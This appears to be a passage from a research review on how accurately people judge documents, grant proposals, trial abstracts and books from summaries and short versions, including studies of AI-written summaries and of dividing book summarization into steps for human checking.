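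That conclusion is too strong as a general rule, because in an experiment by Pu and colleagues, readers of news summaries gave less than half as many exact answers as readers of the full articles. The type of question may explain why the results differ. Pu and colleagues' readers had to supply a specific fact, whereas people taking a multiple-choice exam can often rule out options without finding the relevant sentence, as with some of QuALITY's questions.

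Summaries can be better than the original when the aim is to learn the main points. Reder and Anderson (1980), in *A comparison of texts and their summaries*, compared chapters of college textbooks with summaries of those chapters. People who had studied the summaries did better on tests 20 minutes, a week, and six to twelve months later. Their scores were higher both on questions taken directly from the text and on questions that required combining facts, and they learned related material more easily afterwards. Underlining the main points in the chapters did not remove the difference.

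The tests covered only what the summaries were designed to convey, so leaving out details could not lower a summary's score. They also measured memory, whereas a reviewer usually has the material at hand. The finding is still useful for briefing a committee whose members will be asked about the main conclusions some days later, with nothing in front of them.

### Summaries written by AI

The systems in SUMMAC mostly copied sentences, so their summaries could mislead by leaving things out but rarely by adding claims that the article did not make. Current AI models write new sentences, so they can also make a claim broader than it was in the original. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025), a survey of research on how AI affects its users, describes such overgeneralization as a known problem. It also reports a 2025 study by Etkin and colleagues, in which people with strong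 comprehension skills understood a text less accurately from an AI summary than from the original. Etkin and colleagues suggest that the summaries often left out details needed for a good understanding.

When a document is written for specialists, however, readers who lack the vocabulary to follow it can answer questions more accurately from a rewritten version. In *Improving patient communication and understanding of medical reports through text simplification*, people answered 62% of questions correctly after reading original medical reports and 82% after reading versions that ChatGPT had simplified. For MRI reports, the score rose from 54% to 80%. For pathology reports, the rise from 51% to 61% was not statistically significant. These were plain-language rewrites, so the experiment tested simplification more than shortening.

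A designer can also keep the document and put the summary beside it. *JudgmentLens* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with Chinese court judgments. The system shows an AI-written case summary, a timeline, a diagram of the court's reasoning and a table of the evidence, and clicking an item opens the passage it came from. Sixteen people without legal training each read two 14-page judgments in theft cases, one as an ordinary PDF and the other in JudgmentLens. They answered five questions about each, and a researcher scored the answers out of 10.

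| | PDF | JudgmentLens |
|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 14.7 minutes | 10.4 minutes |
| Comprehension score (out of 10) | 7.75 | 8.81 |
| Self-rated understanding (1 to 7) | 3.95 | 5.45 |
| Workload (1 to 7) | 4.61 | 2.96 |

The time saved was statistically significant, but the difference in comprehension was not. Chen and colleagues point out that the lack of a significant difference doesn't make the two methods equivalent. Their margin of error, from a loss of 0.1 points to a gain of 2.2, is still more reassuring than SUMMAC's. It suggests that the structured view is unlikely to have reduced comprehension by much, at least for judgments and readers like these.

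The results may not be as good in ordinary use, because the sample was small and the researchers had checked the AI-written material against the judgments beforehand. The participants therefore had accurate summaries, so the experiment can't show whether readers would notice an error.

The participants' impressions improved more clearly than their test scores. That matters because many evaluations of AI summaries ask people only for their impressions. *AI meets informed consent*, a commentary on AI summaries of consent forms for clinical trials, reports that in more than 80% of surveys people said the summary had improved their understanding of one trial. They may have been right, but confirming it would require a test of their knowledge.

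### Choosing the length, the focus and the links

Summaries are most reliable for questions about a document's main topic, or about a subject that the summarizer knew in advance, and least reliable for a name, date or condition that nobody thought to ask for. They are also poor evidence that something is absent from the document. A drug trial report, for example, may describe side effects that its summary doesn't mention.

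The right length for a summary depends on which of these questions it has to answer. One line may be enough to decide whether an article concerns a particular news event. In a separate experiment by Hobson and colleagues, 20 students agreed with the outside annotators 85% of the time when they read full articles and 82% of the time when they read one-line summaries written by people, while their time per article fell from 23 to 7 seconds. A summary has to be longer to provide specific facts. In a third part of SUMMAC, evaluators checked whether summaries contained the answers, such as the names of overcrowded prisons, to questions that the systems had not seen. Summaries 35% to 40% as long as the article scored highest.

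SUMMAC's ad hoc results also allow a rough estimate of how much time longer texts take and how many more relevant documents they help analysts find. For 1,000 documents, an analyst who read the longer summaries instead of the 10% summaries would spend another 3.7 hours and find about 75 more relevant documents. Reading full articles instead of the longer summaries would take a further 7 hours and yield about 25 more, but this second gain is uncertain because the difference in recall was not statistically significant.

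If the question is known beforehand, the summary should focus on it. If readers have to find out what is worth asking, they need a general overview first. After the main comparison, Chen and colleagues gave their participants a third judgment and the chatbot DeepSeek. One participant reported not knowing what to ask because they couldn't tell which points were important. Of the 16 participants, 11 ranked the general case summary as the most useful part of JudgmentLens.

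Letting readers adjust a summary is a possible compromise. *ReLay* (2026) compared fixed summaries written by people with interactive ones written by AI, using 50 participants. Participants sent an average of 3.5 messages per research abstract, but those who sent more did not show a clearly larger gain in comprehension. Both versions were summaries, so the comparison doesn't measure what readers lost by not having the original.

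Links to the source let a reader check a claim without searching the whole document, which would help even more with a summary of a book. Thirteen of Chen and colleagues' 16 participants ranked JudgmentLens first for checking claims efficiently, though one complained that a link could open several passages and that all of them had to be read. Five of the 16 said they would trust the plain PDF most for an important decision. A link is most useful if it opens the exact sentence behind a claim, with enough of the surrounding text to show any qualification. A designer can test whether readers use the links to catch mistakes by planting a few errors in the summaries and counting how many of them the readers report.

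## Experts who screen or score from abstracts and short versions

Apart from SUMMAC's analysts, most readers in these experiments were students or paid annotators doing tasks researchers had devised. Medical reviewers, doctors, grant panels and conference organizers judge from abstracts and short versions as part of their work. Several experiments have tested how reliable their judgments are.

### Screening abstracts for systematic reviews

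A systematic review gathers every study that meets a set of criteria, such as all randomized trials of a certain drug. Reviewers read the titles and abstracts from a database search, often thousands of them, and get the full text only for studies that may qualify. *Error rates of human reviewers during abstract screening in systematic reviews* cites estimates that screening takes 0.9 minutes for an abstract and 7 minutes for a full text.

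In *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies*, Gartlehner, Affengruber and colleagues (2020) measured what reviewers miss at the abstract stage. They recruited 280 volunteers through Cochrane Crowd, an online platform where people help sort medical studies. After a training exercise, each volunteer screened up to 100 abstracts on either a drug topic or a public health topic, assigned at random. The volunteers made 24,942 decisions on 2,000 abstracts, about 12 per abstract. The reference answers came from two published systematic reviews.

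In the table, sensitivity (also called recall) is the share of relevant studies accepted, and specificity is the share of irrelevant studies rejected. The last two rows show what the trial's rates would produce in a hypothetical batch of 1,000 abstracts, 50 of them relevant.

| | One reader | Two readers |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (95% margin) | 86.6% (80.6 to 91.2) | 97.5% (95.1 to 98.8) |
| Specificity (95% margin) | 79.2% (77.4 to 80.9) | 68.7% (66.4 to 71.0) |
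| Relevant studies missed, out of 50 | 7 | 1 |
| Irrelevant studies sent to full reading, out of 950 | 198 | 297 |

Specificity is lower with two readers, as expected if a study goes on to full reading whenever either reader accepts it. At the reading times above, the second reader in this example adds 15 hours of screening abstracts and 12 hours of screening full texts. The team finds five or six more relevant studies, each taking about five hours of extra work. That is a small amount of time for a review that will guide treatment, but perhaps too much for a quick briefing.

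The second reader can skip the abstracts the first has accepted, because those studies will be read in full anyway. This can save almost a quarter of the time spent on abstracts. But a second reader who knows that the first rejected every abstract in the pile may be more likely to reject them too.

A second reader helps so much because most misses are one person's lapses. If two readers made mistakes independently, both would miss a given relevant study 1.8% of the time (13.4% of 13.4%), close to the actual 2.5%. If the abstracts had lacked the decisive information, both readers would usually have missed the same studies.

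Reviewers who screen alone vary widely in how many relevant studies they miss. Waffenschmidt and colleagues (2019) examined 23 single screenings from four earlier evaluations. Reviewers missed a median of 5% of relevant studies, and 58% in the worst case. *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews using prioritization tools* describes a 2016 study by Pham in which single screening substantially changed the conclusions in three of six cases.

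Waffenschmidt and colleagues consider a single reader acceptable for rapid reviews if that reader is experienced. The randomized trial gives little support for requiring experience. In *The accuracy of single- versus dual-reviewer abstract screening* (2020), Gartlehner and Affengruber report that neither experience with literature reviews nor knowledge of the subject had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. The topic seemed to matter more. In preliminary figures, single readers missed 9% of relevant studies on the drug topic, where only randomized trials qualified, and 16% on the public health topic, where other study designs also qualified.

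Training may also matter. Volunteers screened 10,198 records for *Cognitive bias modification for social anxiety* and found 109 of the 123 eligible studies. The review team partly blamed the 14 misses on a training module with only five practice records. Clear criteria and practice on difficult cases may therefore help a lone reader more than seniority does.

### Judging a trial from its abstract

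A second reader is less useful when the abstract is misleading, because both readers see the same slant. Medical researchers call reporting "spin" when it makes a treatment look more beneficial than the results show.

Boutron and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results*, measured the effect of spin in a randomized trial called SPIIN. They took 30 published abstracts of cancer trials, each of which overstated the benefit of a treatment that had no statistically significant effect on the main outcome. They then wrote a second version of each abstract without the spin, kept the length nearly the same and replaced the treatments' names with neutral labels.

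*Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reprints one of these pairs. In a trial of 400 breast cancer patients, the disease took a median of 5.4 months to progress with treatment A and 3.4 months with comparator B, a difference that chance could easily explain. Both versions of the abstract give these figures. The original concludes that treatment A was "at least as effective" as the comparator, while the rewritten version concludes that it was "not more effective".

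The ASCO Post's *Abstract 'Spin' Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome* describes a study in which 300 clinicians each read one abstract and rated, from 0 to 10, how likely the treatment was to benefit patients. Clinicians who read an abstract with spin gave an average rating of 3.6, while those who read one without it gave 2.9. The difference was 0.71 points, with a confidence interval of 0.07 to 1.35.

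This is a small effect, about a quarter of the standard deviation of the ratings. If we picked one clinician from each group at random, the one who had read the version with spin would give the higher rating about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if spin had no effect. The choice of clinician therefore mattered more than the wording. But averaging over a panel reduces the differences between individuals without removing the effect of spin, which pushes the average in one direction. A shift of 0.71 points could change many decisions if most treatments score close to the cutoff.

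The clinicians did seem to sense a problem, because when the abstract contained spin they rated trials as less rigorous (4.5 compared with 5.1) and were more interested in reading the full article (5.1 compared with 4.3). No group in SPIIN read the articles, so the trial can't show how much reading them would have corrected the ratings. A full article contains more of the evidence, but often has spin too. *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* found spin in 57% of the abstracts and 67% of the main texts of 93 reports with nonsignificant main results.

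Stating the main result clearly may be enough to protect readers from an overstated conclusion. Shinohara, Aoki and colleagues (2017), in *Influence of overstated abstract conclusions on clinicians*, randomly assigned 622 Japanese primary care physicians to abstracts with or without an overstated conclusion. Unlike Boutron and colleagues in the SPIIN trial, they made sure every abstract named the main outcome and gave its result. The overstated conclusions raised the ratings of benefit by only 0.07 points, with a margin of error from −0.28 to 0.42. The comparison with SPIIN is only suggestive, because the margins of error overlap and the physicians and abstracts were different. Even so, requiring every summary to state the main outcome and its result would take very little effort.

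The same requirement makes sense for summaries written by AI. Yun and colleagues gave the SPIIN abstracts to 22 language models, and spin raised every model's rating of the treatment by more than it had raised the clinicians'. The spin carried over when the models rewrote the abstracts in plain language. Three models rated the treatment 2.5 to 4.3 points higher from rewrites of abstracts with spin than from rewrites of the neutral versions. Human readers might have reacted less to the rewrites, and the figures may not apply to current models, since those tested date from 2024 or earlier.

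### Reviewing shortened grant proposals

Grant review has no correct answers to check against, so researchers can only compare the decisions from a short procedure with those of a full panel. A second full panel would have decided some applications differently.

Herbert, Graves and colleagues (2015), in *Using simplified peer review processes to fund research*, tested two short procedures on 72 proposals to Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council. The official panels of 12 met for a week and worked from applications of around 100 pages. In one short procedure, seven-person panels met for a day and a half and read only the nine-page research plan and two pages on each chief investigator's record. In the other, two reviewers read the research plan separately and never met.

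The seven-person panels made the same decision as the official panels on 72% of the proposals, and the pairs of reviewers did so on 74%. Both figures are just below the 75% that Australian researchers had called acceptable in a survey. Review cost A$1,109 per proposal with a seven-person panel, A$359 with a pair, and A$1,649 with the official process. Herbert and colleagues judged the agreement reasonable and recommended that funders consider simplifying their procedures.

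Agreement looks high partly because most proposals fail. The official panels funded only 15 of the 72, so rejecting every proposal unread would have matched 79% of their decisions. Of those 15 proposals, the seven-person panels chose six and the pairs chose one.

A fairer measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance, given how many proposals each side funds:

agreement beyond chance = (agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (100% − chance agreement)

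On this measure, the short procedures can be compared with two full reviews of the same work. *Funding grant proposals for scientific research* describes a test in which the US National Science Foundation had 75 funded and 75 unfunded proposals reviewed again, and a quarter of the decisions changed. NeurIPS (2021), a machine learning conference, reports that two full committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers in 2014.

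| Comparison | Agreement | Chance agreement | Agreement beyond chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two full reviews, National Science Foundation | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| Two full committees, NeurIPS | 74% | 62.5% | 31% |
| Seven-person panel and official panel | 72% | 65% | 20% |
| Two separate reviewers and official panel | 74% | 74% | none |

The pairs of reviewers therefore did no better than chance at predicting which proposals the official panels would fund. The seven-person panels did somewhat better, but not as well as a second full review did in the other two settings. With only 72 proposals, the true agreement for either short procedure could be considerably higher or lower. The short procedures also had fewer reviewers and different scoring rules, so the lower agreement may not come from the shorter text.

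*Do grant proposal texts matter for funding decisions?* (Simsek, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2024) isolated the effect of the proposal text. The Dutch Research Council recruited 41 additional panelists for the first round of a competition for grants of €800,000. About half, chosen at random, saw each applicant's CV and full proposal, and the others saw the CV and a one-paragraph summary. The researchers checked how often each additional panelist ranked two applications in the same order as a regular panelist who had the full proposals.

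Panelists with the full proposal agreed with the regular panelists 58.9% of the time, and those with the summary agreed 55.2% of the time. Chance agreement would be 50%. The difference was not statistically significant, but if the estimates are right, the summary removed about 40% of the agreement beyond chance. When asked about the quality of the proposal alone, two panelists who had both read the full proposal agreed only 53.4% of the time. The summary lowered agreement so little partly because panelists agreed little even after reading the full proposal.

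### Reviewers who use AI summaries

No published trial appears to have had reviewers score papers or proposals from AI summaries alone. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest experiment, run at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. Of 16,877 papers whose authors allowed AI assistance, the organizers randomly moved 1,686 to reviewers who could not use language models. Many reviewers of the remaining papers could use a model to understand the paper or polish their writing, but not to evaluate the paper.

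The two groups of papers had almost the same acceptance rate (27.0% without AI assistance and 26.5% with it), and their average scores differed by no more than 0.01 points on a six-point scale. This is weak evidence about summaries, because all reviewers still had to read the body of the paper. Also, 22.5% of the reviewers who were banned from using AI admitted in a survey that they had used a model. Similar averages don't show that the same papers would have succeeded under both policies.

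*Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) describes two researchers who screened 280 papers using abstracts and AI summaries, correcting the summaries by hand for omissions and invented content. They chose the 31 most relevant papers, and the AI model Claude chose its own 31. The two lists shared six papers, compared with the three or four expected by chance. Nobody established which list was better, but the model could not have replaced these two readers.

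AI scores for grant proposals have a similar problem. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) found that individual reviewers' scores were closer to each other than to the best model's. AI scores did track the average of several reviewers more closely than individual reviewers tracked each other, but an average is easier to predict because individual quirks partly cancel out.

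### A quick first pass followed by full reading

Many organizations use a short version only to decide which texts to read in full. Readers can then correct wrong acceptances when they read the full text, but wrong rejections are permanent and usually go unnoticed.

The 2020 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence checked how often its quick screening rejected papers that full review would accept. Bessiere (2021) explains in *Lessons learned from Summary Reject phase* that seven or ten experts were to spend 5 to 10 minutes on each paper and vote on whether it should get a full review. An area chair then decided. The chairs marked 2,268 of 4,734 papers for rejection. Bessiere sent a random 100 of these to full review under different supervisors, and 8 were accepted.

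An error rate of 8% implies that about 180 of the rejected papers would have passed a full review. The conference accepted 583 papers by the normal route, so the quick pass may have removed almost a quarter of the papers that full reviewers would have accepted. Because the sample was small, the true share could be anywhere from an eighth to more than a third.

Bessiere, who had designed the procedure and was not a neutral judge of it, read the reviews of the eight papers and thought only two were clear losses. The full reviewers may have been too generous to some of the others. For both clear losses, most of the quick readers had voted for a full review, but the area chair had overruled them. Letting the votes decide, with a threshold of about two thirds in favor, would have saved both papers and raised the number of full reviews only from 2,466 to 2,592.

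The first pass also took more expert time than it sounds. Seven to ten readers spent 5 to 10 minutes each, for a total of 35 to 100 minutes per paper.

Rejecting only when the first reader is very confident avoids more mistakes but saves less work. NeurIPS (2019) asked its area chairs to identify the weakest quarter of their papers before seeing any reviews and to state their confidence. Only rejections at the highest confidence level looked safe, and acting on them would have spared reviewers less than 4% of the submissions.

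Another safeguard is to reject a proposal only when several assessments agree. The funder La Caixa uses an AI model to score proposals and sends the lowest-scoring ones to two experts for a quick review, according to *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026). A proposal misses the full review by three experts only if the model gives it a low score and both quick reviewers judge it weak. In the Australian process that Herbert and colleagues studied, a panel member could rescue any proposal from the bottom third.

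An organization can estimate how many good papers or proposals its first pass rejects by sending a random sample of the rejections to full review, without telling the reviewers which ones they are. The sample has to be large, because even if reviewers accepted none of 100 sampled rejections, about 3% of all rejections could still be mistakes, or 60 out of every 2,000.

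## Judging book summaries from summaries of the parts

Reading even a sample of books in full takes a long time. The readers whom Wu and colleagues employed at OpenAI needed more than 12 hours on average to read one. The team therefore trained a version of the language model GPT-3 to summarize whole books, mostly novels, using judgments from people who had not read the books. Each judgment covered one small step in the summarizing.

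### The procedure

Software cuts the book into passages of about 450 words, and the model summarizes each passage. The software then joins 10 to 13 of these summaries, and the model summarizes the result. This continues until one summary covers the whole book. Each step usually shortens the text by a factor of 5 to 10, though by less at the top. An average book has about 200 passages and 20 summaries at the next level, with two more levels above those.

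With round numbers, the tree for a 90,000-word book could look like this:

```
1 book summary (200 words)
└─ condenses 4 part summaries x 100 words = 400 words (2 times shorter)
   └─ each condenses 5 section summaries x 100 words = 500 words (5 times shorter)
      └─ each condenses 10 passage summaries x 75 words = 750 words (7.5 times shorter)
         └─ each condenses 1 passage of the book = 450 words (6 times shorter)
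```

At any point in the tree, a reader either writes a summary for the model to imitate or chooses the better of two that the model wrote. These choices train a reward model, as in other uses of RLHF. Readers look for accuracy, coherence and coverage of important points. Higher in the tree, they also look for abstraction, which means describing larger developments instead of listing events.

Readers judge a summary only against its direct input, the text the model was condensing. They also see summaries of what came just before, to help them follow the story. Above the bottom level, the direct input consists of other summaries, so a reader should accept a false statement as accurate if the input contains it. In the example, the reader who judges the book summary compares it with 400 words of summaries, less than half a percent of the book's length.

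### What a judgment costs

At the bottom level, readers took about 2.5 minutes to read a passage, 4 minutes to write a summary and 1.5 minutes to compare two summaries. They usually made three comparisons per passage, which spread the reading time over all three. Across all levels, writing one summary or making three comparisons generally took 10 to 15 minutes, including reading.

A person needed over 12 hours to read a whole book and over an hour to summarize it. Thirteen hours is 52 times 15 minutes, which explains the estimate that whole-book data would cost more than 50 times as much. In the time it took to produce 100,000 local summaries and comparisons, readers could have summarized at most 2,000 books.

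The ratio is smaller if each reader does several tasks after reading the book once. If someone read for 12 hours and then compared 20 pairs of book summaries at 5 minutes each, a comparison would take an average of 41 minutes including reading time, roughly ten times as long as a local one. Wu and colleagues mention having each reader write several summaries, but found it hard to get distinct ones from the same person.

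The time saved also depends on what the judgments are for. Training needs only a sample of the steps, because what a model learns from some passages carries over to others. Models trained on only the opening part of each tree did about as well on whole books as models trained on all of it. But someone who has to approve one book summary can't rely on a sample in the same way. Checking every step in the example means checking 225 summaries, and reading the 200 passages alone would take over eight hours at 2.5 minutes each. Splitting the work into steps makes it easier to divide among several people but doesn't reduce the total time much.

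A faster option is to trace selected claims down the tree, which OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) lists among the method's advantages. In the example, following one claim from the book summary to its source passage means reading 2,100 words, which takes about nine minutes at normal speed. This works for a fact that comes from a single passage, but it can't reveal anything the summary has left out.

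### What readers of the whole book found

To evaluate the finished summaries, Wu and colleagues chose the 40 most popular books of 2020 on the review site Goodreads, which were too recent to be in GPT-3's training data. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the models' summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. They agreed on the relative quality of the models' summaries nearly 80% of the time.

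Just over 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6, which OpenAI describes as similar to the average human summary, and over 15% got a 5. On average, the models' summaries scored well below the human ones. Only six of the 40 books were nonfiction, but they had five of the seven highest average ratings for model summaries. The results for novels may therefore underestimate how well models summarize reports and articles, though six books are not much evidence.

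The most important result for designing a reading procedure is that whole-book ratings were lower than the ratings at any single level of the tree. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors that accumulate from one level to the next. If 95% of the statements in each summary are faithful to its direct input, a reader who checks any one level against its input will find 95% correct. But after the four steps in the example, only about 81% of the statements in the book summary will be true to the book (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95), assuming that errors occur independently and no later step corrects them. With 90% at each step, the figure is about 66%.

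Accumulated errors may not explain the whole gap. The people who read the full books had just written their own summaries, which probably made them stricter, and Wu and colleagues did not have the same people rate the individual steps. Even so, a good average from checks of individual steps is not an estimate of the whole summary's quality.

### How a mistake passes every check

In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the passage alone does not, and the model summarized it as a marriage proposal. A reader who has only the passage has little reason to object. At the next level, the input includes the proposal, so a reader there should mark it as accurate.

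Omissions are harder to prevent because a book summary can leave out a key detail or central theme even when readers were right to approve the summary of every passage. An early detail in a mystery may not seem important until the end, and resentment between two characters may build up through small signs, each too minor to belong in the summary of its passage. According to the readers, one summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency. They complained most often that the model confused characters with one another, and next most often that it tended to collect unimportant details.

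A summary is more likely to answer a question if the model is given that question from the start. In an informal test with 100 questions from NarrativeQA, Wu and colleagues inserted the question at every step of the tree. They judged that the final text answered 29 of the questions correctly, compared with 10 for ordinary summaries. But every new question requires another pass through the whole book.

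Poor summaries at the lower levels also made the higher levels harder to judge. Readers agreed with each other less when the input summaries were less coherent. This is one of several possible reasons training on the full tree did not improve the results.

Wu and colleagues would have preferred readers to judge each summary against the whole stretch of the book it covers, using the lower summaries as a guide and opening the book when something was confusing or contradictory. They decided against this partly because it would have made the readers' task harder, and partly because their models could process only about 1,500 words at a time. That length limit has largely disappeared, since some models could process a whole novel by 2024.

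Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, tried a similar remedy with the model that writes the summaries. At each merging step, they gave it relevant passages from the source along with the lower-level summaries. They then checked the claims in summaries of one novel by hand. With the added passages, 73% of the claims were correct, compared with 59% for ordinary merging. When the model got passages instead of summaries, only 49% were correct.

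The first two percentages appear to represent 16 and 13 claims out of 22, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But an automatic comparison with expert summaries of 194 books ranked the three methods in the same order. Summaries written from passages alone tended to focus on minor details, such as casual dialogue. A reader would probably also do best with both, using the summary for an overview and the passages to check its accuracy.

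### Checking claim by claim

People who already know a book can check a summary without the 12 hours of reading. For *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) hired 14 people who had read recent books for pleasure. Five AI models summarized 26 of these books, using the same method of merging summaries. GPT-4 then split the summaries into 3,158 claims. The readers marked each claim as faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify, and gave their reasons, quoting the book where they could.

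Readers marked 91% of the claims in Claude 3 Opus's summaries as faithful, compared with 69% to 78% for the other four models. Summaries contained about 24 claims on average, so few were faithful throughout (at most five of the 130). The models date from early 2024, so the error rates probably don't apply to current ones, but the study's findings about checking are likely to remain useful for longer.

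Many of the errors could not be disproved by a single sentence in the book. Of 205 unfaithful claims that Kim and colleagues analyzed, 37% contradicted the text directly, including one that described a marriage as a brief affair. Another 50% required indirect reasoning to disprove. For example, one summary said that a character stirs up tensions with a palace servant. The reader rejected this because the scene only shows a different character being protective of someone, and nothing in the book implies tension.

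The quotations were often too short for someone who had not read the book to judge whether a claim was true. They contained pronouns where the claims had names, and no short quotation was enough to judge a claim about the book's themes. Kim and colleagues found a similar problem when they used GPT-4 Turbo to check claims about seven of the books. Its F-score for identifying unfaithful claims was 0.26 with the readers' quotations and 0.39 with the entire book. Claude 3 Opus did best, at 0.58 with the entire book, but Kim and colleagues still considered this too low to rely on.

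Checking a summary's claims one at a time can't detect omissions, because every claim may be true, and it can miss mistakes in the order of events. Kim and colleagues therefore also asked readers for a general comment on each summary. Readers complained of omissions in 52% of the summaries by Claude 3 Opus, the most faithful model, and in 65% to 85% of those by the others. They also found chronological mistakes in a third to three fifths of each model's summaries.

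Detailed checking is slow even for people who know the book. Each reader took about 11 hours to check five summaries, or more than five minutes per claim, and earned $200. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) describes a similar check of individual sentences in summaries and reports that finding the relevant evidence in the document took the most time.

### What different procedures catch

In FABLES, a second reader covered only two of the books and agreed with the first on 91% of 115 claims. Readers can agree because they miss the same errors, although researchers usually treat such agreement as evidence that a check is reliable.

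Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024), in *STORYSUMM*, tested this by checking the same summaries in three ways. They took 32 amateur stories, most of them shorter than a page, and had three AI models summarize each one. The 96 summaries then went through these procedures:

- Three freelancers judged every sentence and explained any error. A summary failed if at least two of them marked the same sentence.
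- Three of the researchers judged each summary as a whole and discussed their disagreements until they reached a common verdict. They had initially agreed on only 46% of the summaries.
- GPT-4 listed possible errors in each summary. Three other freelancers accepted or rejected each suggestion with a written reason, then judged the summary.

Subbiah and colleagues combined the results into a final set of labels, keeping every error from the first two procedures and those from the third that they confirmed on review. By these labels, 60 summaries were flawed and 36 were sound. The counts in the table are calculated from their published percentages.

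| Procedure | Flawed summaries caught, out of 60 | Share of flawed summaries accepted | Sound summaries rejected, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelancers, sentence by sentence | 35 | 42% | 0 |
| Researchers, with discussion | 43 | 28% | 0 |
| Freelancers with GPT-4's suggestions | 50 | 17% | 15 |

The zeros in the last column result from how Subbiah and colleagues defined the final labels. They labeled a summary flawed if it failed either of the first two procedures, so neither procedure could reject a summary labeled sound.

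The freelancers who judged the summaries sentence by sentence agreed with each other almost perfectly, yet they accepted 25 flawed summaries. Without the other two procedures, 64% of the summaries would have appeared faithful, instead of 38%. The first procedure caught two flawed summaries that both others missed, the second caught four and the third caught six.

The errors readers missed were mostly small details or slight changes of meaning, while everyone tended to notice mistakes about the main events. In one summary, a man turns a woman down and calls her a Karen, but in the story the man's husband says this. Only the readers with GPT-4's suggestions caught the mistake, which is obvious once someone points it out.

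The same suggestions also persuaded readers that some correct statements were errors. For example, GPT-4 objected to calling one character the victim of a curse. The readers agreed because the curse was aimed at her father, although she suffers from it too. Readers who get critiques written by a model, as in the 2022 experiments by Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI, face the same risk. A list of suspected errors is useful when missing an error would be serious, but someone has to review the claims that readers reject.

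The choice of readers mattered at least as much as the procedure. In a preliminary test, Subbiah and colleagues asked four people from each of two freelance platforms whether whole summaries were faithful. Readers from Amazon Mechanical Turk judged 97% of the summaries faithful, compared with 64% for readers from Upwork and 45% for the researchers themselves.

Judging a summary as a whole may also hide individual errors. *Averaging Bias* (2026) compares human labels from four existing collections of summaries with judgments of the individual sentences, and concludes that the labels are "not locally faithful". Asking about each sentence makes it harder for a good overall impression to outweigh one false statement. But finding omissions still requires judging the whole summary, so a careful procedure needs both.

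Readers sometimes disagree without any of them being mistaken. *Is the Top Still Spinning?* (Subbiah, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up to StorySumm, found that most of the claims marked as unfaithful were also open to interpretation. One summary mentions aliens where the story has only "strange figure(s)" and a beam of light. Many readers accept the inference, while others correctly object that the story never confirms it.

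Summaries written by people have the same problem. Three readers gave the same verdict on 76% of the claims in summaries by graduate students and 73% of those in AI summaries, a difference that was not statistically significant. When a model rewrote the claims to stay closer to the story, agreement rose by 21 percentage points. A reasonable reader could therefore defend some of the 60 flawed summaries in StorySumm. A designer can reduce such disputes by allowing "ambiguous" as a verdict, or by requiring summaries to leave open whatever the source leaves open.

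Discussion between readers can settle some of the remaining disputes. For *LongNovel* (2026), a collection of summaries of Chinese novels, specialists in Chinese language and literature marked the invented sentences and explained each decision. They had no strict time limit, and pairs who disagreed talked until they reached a consensus. This method is suitable for creating reference answers but too slow for routine approval.

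### Whether a judgment can be divided

Wu and colleagues took their approach from earlier proposals for supervising AI systems on tasks too large for a person to check. They give the example of a report on ways to limit climate change. Someone could first ask for a list of the most promising measures, then ask how effective each one is, and keep asking narrower questions until each is small enough for a person to judge.

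Such a procedure assumes that people can judge each part correctly without seeing the whole, but the dance in *Pride and Prejudice* is a counterexample. It also assumes that correct judgments of the parts add up to a correct judgment of the whole, which isn't true for the theme that no passage summary mentions. Wu and colleagues write that task decomposition "could be fundamentally limiting". They expect some improvement if a model learns to divide each task, instead of software cutting the text at fixed lengths, but doubt this would solve every problem.

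Dividing the text may do less harm when the aim is a general rating. Yang and Jin (2025), in *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?*, had AI models rate new novels and compared their scores with readers' average Goodreads ratings. The models averaged separate scores for each chapter, updated a single score after every chapter, or rated the book from a summary with sample paragraphs. Averaging and the summary both worked better than updating. This is only indirect evidence about human readers, and even the commercial models matched the Goodreads ratings poorly. Misunderstanding one chapter also matters less when predicting popularity than when judging accuracy, because it barely changes an average but can make a summary false.

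Research may be harder to divide than a novel. Bowkis and colleagues consider reviewers who must decide from a large body of AI-written studies whether a new AI model is safe to use. One smaller question might be how much reviewers can learn about the new model from an experiment on a specially built test model. Experts could disagree about that as much as about the overall decision. Bowkis and colleagues argue that dividing the task is still useful as long as each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole, but they consider it an open question whether this is true of AI safety research.

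Even correct judgments of the parts can be hard to combine. If each of ten studies has a 20% chance of being wrong, and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on the same assumption, and that assumption has a 10% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong could be 10%. A reviewer who checks one study at a time may judge its uncertainty correctly without knowing that the other nine rely on the same assumption. According to Bowkis and colleagues, existing methods for dividing up supervision have no satisfactory way to account for such connections.

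They suggest reducing the number of parts by having an AI system replace a large body of research with a few new, more informative studies. A second system would try to predict the original conclusions from those studies alone, and its accuracy would measure how much information the new studies had kept. A high score would not show that the original conclusions were right, so human reviewers would still have to judge the new studies.

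## Giving readers excerpts and opposing arguments

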